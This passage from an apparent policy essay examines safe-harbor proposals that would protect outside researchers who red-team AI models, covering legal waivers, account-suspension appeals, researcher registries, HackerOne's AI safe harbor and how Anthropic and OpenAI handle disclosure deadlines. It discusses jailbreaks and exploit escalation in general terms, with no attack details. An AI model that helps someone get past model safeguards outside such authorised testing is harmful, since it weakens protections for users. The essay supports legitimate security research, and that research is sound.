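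These accounts show that suspensions happened, but not how common they were. The authors relied on conversations with colleagues who had gone ahead with such research, and acknowledged that this left out anyone the terms had deterred. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Some colleagues had chosen milder attacks to avoid trouble or shared their findings only with close contacts. Others preferred to study Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers worry about getting jobs at the companies they criticise, a concern that no promise about lawsuits or accounts would remove.

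The first promise is a legal safe harbor. The company would treat good-faith testing as authorised under anti-hacking law and waive any terms of service that forbade it. If somebody else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith. In return, the tester would stay within scope, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could no longer be the only judge of good faith. But its promise can't bind prosecutors, so the tester could still face criminal charges.

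The second promise, a technical safe harbor, protects researchers' accounts. A company could let universities, charities or a public research programme vouch for researchers before they start. Each organisation would give its researchers traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already served as a go-between for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a company could review suspensions through an appeals process with published criteria and, ideally, an independent reviewer.

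The authors also sketched a way to combine the two:

1. Researchers register their names, institutions, topics and dates before they start.
2. When the company's systems flag an account, staff look for it in the register. If it isn't there, they can suspend it.
3. If it is there, they check that the institution is a recognised one, that the forbidden prompts match the registered topic, and that the researcher hasn't broken the disclosure rules.
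4. A researcher who still loses the account can appeal, and gets a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

This would suit a university laboratory much better than an independent tester. Shreateh was unemployed when he found the Facebook flaw and had no institution to vouch for him. A pseudonymous jailbreaker such as Pliny the Liberator would have to give a real name. The appeals process could help such people only if the reviewer considered their conduct as well as their affiliation.

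### From a proposal to a badge

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the safe harbor proposal. The following February, the Stanford policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reported that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection, although many had promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find flaws. The brief credited three companies with partial progress. OpenAI had widened its safe harbor, Anthropic had started paying for universal jailbreaks, and Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" if the tester reported the results. The brief recommended that legislators require protection if companies would not offer it voluntarily.

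*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, calls for safe harbors, a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of AI flaws, and a way to send each report to every company it affects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports the same plan and describes how it could work. Meta, for example, might subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

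FLARE-AI, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues released in June 2026, is an attempt to build such a system. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and worked with groups including CERT, MITRE, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A tester fills in one form and can download the resulting report or send it to several developers and coordinators. If a coordinator has the report from the start, it matters less if one company closes its copy. But a tester who reports a flaw in Anthropic's systems to a coordinator straight away would seem to break Anthropic's secrecy rule, unless Anthropic has agreed to the disclosure.

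In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbor for AI research, which gave the legal half of the proposal a standard text. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if a third party does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying that the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

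HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide lists successors to the 2024 proposal among its influences. Its new AI safe harbor covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and a company that adopts it can't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they are supposed to consult common research practice. But the guide deals with legal action and doesn't promise to keep anyone's account open. New programmes get HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default, but must opt in to the AI one.

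The table combines the 2024 review and the Stanford brief with later policies where available. The entries for Meta and Cohere may be out of date.

| Company | Promise not to sue | Tests of what the model will say or do | Suspended accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, within its bounty rules | Covers some "model issues research" | Appeal to its support team |
| Anthropic | Yes, if Anthropic accepts that the tester acted in good faith | Needs prior authorisation | No appeals process found in 2024 |
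| Google | For security research | Only within its testing programmes | No appeals process found in 2024 |
| Meta | For security research, if Meta accepts that the tester acted in good faith | Covers some data leaks from Llama 2 | No appeals process found in 2024 |
| Cohere | No explicit promise | Allowed if the tester reports harmful results | No appeals process found in 2024 |

In May 2026, Anthropic's bounty had neither of HackerOne's two safe harbors on record. Anthropic's earlier HackerOne programme, since merged into the bounty, did have the safe harbor for ordinary security research. The blank entries could be an oversight, because Anthropic still makes its own promise not to sue. OpenAI runs its bounty through Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, so OpenAI would have to adopt similar wording separately. Neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

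The ban on retaliation in the European code of practice comes closest to a technical safe harbor, but it may not cover someone testing from an ordinary account.

### Three objections

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not escape punishment by calling themselves researchers, because a safe harbor protects people based on what they did. A company could still sue someone who stole data or published an attack without warning. This argument works well for lawsuits, because a court has time to examine the evidence. But a company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the prompts are still arriving, and suspension is one of its few defences against an attacker who retries a jailbreak until it works. It could therefore keep its filters on for registered researchers, and let only testers it has vetted ask the most dangerous biological questions.

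A related objection is that companies can't tell from a prompt whether the sender means harm. The safe harbor proposal acknowledges that this is the hardest part of protecting accounts, and would give the company information from outside the conversation. As a hypothetical example of how much that could help, suppose a company suspends 10,000 accounts in a month, and 100 belong to genuine researchers. If all the researchers appeal, along with 5% of everyone else, reviewers get 595 appeals, of which only 17% are from researchers. But if 80 of the researchers and ten impostors had registered beforehand, staff could check those 90 accounts first, and 89% of them would belong to researchers.

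The other 20 researchers are no better off, however. Registration also reveals what the company's critics plan to test, so the company might repair only that weakness before the study starts and leave similar ones open. An independent body could hold the register instead and tell the company only whether a flagged account was registered and whether its prompts matched the plan.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. HackerOne tries to limit this by saying that nobody may remove protection retroactively. A company that has turned on the AI safe harbor must also ask HackerOne's staff to turn it off. Anthropic says that flaws reported before a policy change remain under the old policy, though that may not help a tester who hasn't yet sent the report. Testers can protect themselves a little by saving a dated copy of the rules before they begin. None of this obliges a company to keep its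 promise for future research, which is partly why Klyman and colleagues want legislation as a fallback.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that legislators protect testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions, but without blanket immunity. Until legislators act, companies could make similar commitments by contract. Longpre and colleagues conceded that their critics' objections deserved fuller discussion and that nobody had measured how a safe harbor would affect misuse. A company could start to measure this effect by offering the protection to a limited group for a year, then publishing how many registered accounts it flagged and how many of those turned out to be malicious.

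### Would a safe harbor cover escalation?

Under the 2024 proposal, a tester who builds a stronger exploit after a company dismisses their finding keeps the same protection, provided they use their own accounts and follow the other rules. The proposal covers any model behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, so the company couldn't remove the protection by classifying a jailbreak as a safety matter. It could still exclude a particular system, as OpenAI excluded the forum that Hacktron attacked.

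Under Anthropic's existing rules, whether a tester may escalate depends on why Anthropic rejected the report. If a reviewer says that a flaw has no proven impact, the tester can argue that a fuller demonstration in their own account is now the minimum needed to prove it. If the reviewer accepts that the attack works but considers the behaviour intended, the tester no longer needs to prove that the flaw exists. A more powerful exploit might still change the reviewer's mind about the design, but the tester would have a weaker case for calling it minimal. The tester could avoid this problem by sending a short email to the address Anthropic gives for such questions, asking permission for one specific demonstration.

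Publishing is riskier, because the proposal asks testers to keep quiet for the agreed period and counts publication without advance notice against them when a company reviews a suspended account. Naceri and bikini would therefore have had no protection for most of their releases. A tester who waits out an agreed 90 days should stay protected even if the company rejected the report on the first day, because the company's consent isn't a condition. Details that would be illegal to release must stay secret for longer.

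Rehberger's report on Claude shows a weakness in a fixed 90-day rule, because he would have risked losing his protection by publishing within days of Anthropic mistakenly closing the report. For ordinary security flaws, a safe harbor could let testers publish a general warning soon after a final rejection, once they have given the company a chance to reconsider, but still require them to withhold the exploit. For a jailbreak that could help someone make a weapon, the company's rejection shouldn't permit testers to publish any of the details.

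### The deadlines companies set for others

Anthropic and OpenAI also report flaws that their staff and models find in other people's software. Like independent red-teamers, they face slow or unwilling developers, but they give themselves more freedom to publish.

| | When the company reports someone else's flaw | When an outsider reports the company's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usual deadline | 90 days; 30 or 45 days from January 2027 | None; the tester waits for written confirmation |
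| Anthropic's rule for silence | Aims to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | Promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, with no remedy if it doesn't |
| OpenAI's usual deadline | None; it normally waits for the developer's consent | None; older bounty rules aimed to authorise publication within 90 days |
| OpenAI's rule for inaction | May publish without consent | No stated right for the tester to publish |

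Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* makes allowances for developers. They can get 14 extra days if they are making progress, and Anthropic normally accepts their view of a flaw's severity. After a fix, it generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details. But when attackers are already using a flaw, it aims to publish after seven days, whatever the developer thinks of its severity.

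Anthropic might have struggled to meet its new deadlines in Rehberger's case. It was still preparing an update for the same weakness in Claude Cowork 83 days after his report. That is within 90 days but well beyond 30 or 45.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other developers' software. It sets no timetable, but OpenAI may publish if a developer is unresponsive, unlikely to act or insufficiently diligent, or if the two sides disagree about severity or patching. A dismissed red-teamer most wants to publish in the same circumstances. Tenable asked six times for news about a ChatGPT flaw, with no recorded answer, and could have justified publication under OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI also says it generally won't join other companies' bounty programmes, so it avoids the kind of secrecy rules that its own bounty imposes.

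Some of the difference is reasonable. Security engineers at both companies check reports before sending them, whereas a public inbox receives many mistaken ones. Short deadlines also work badly for model flaws that have no complete fix. But many flaws in AI products are ordinary software errors or data leaks that the company can repair on its own servers. For these, it should usually be able to meet a shorter deadline than the makers of the software it reports on.

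In May 2026 Anthropic relaxed its secrecy rules for the larger partners in Project Glasswing, according to Quartz (2026). They can now share their findings, previously kept inside the programme, with regulators, software maintainers and the public. The partners decide what to share but must still follow responsible disclosure standards. Anthropic could give independent testers a narrower version of that freedom by letting them take a rejected report to CERT/CC without asking first.
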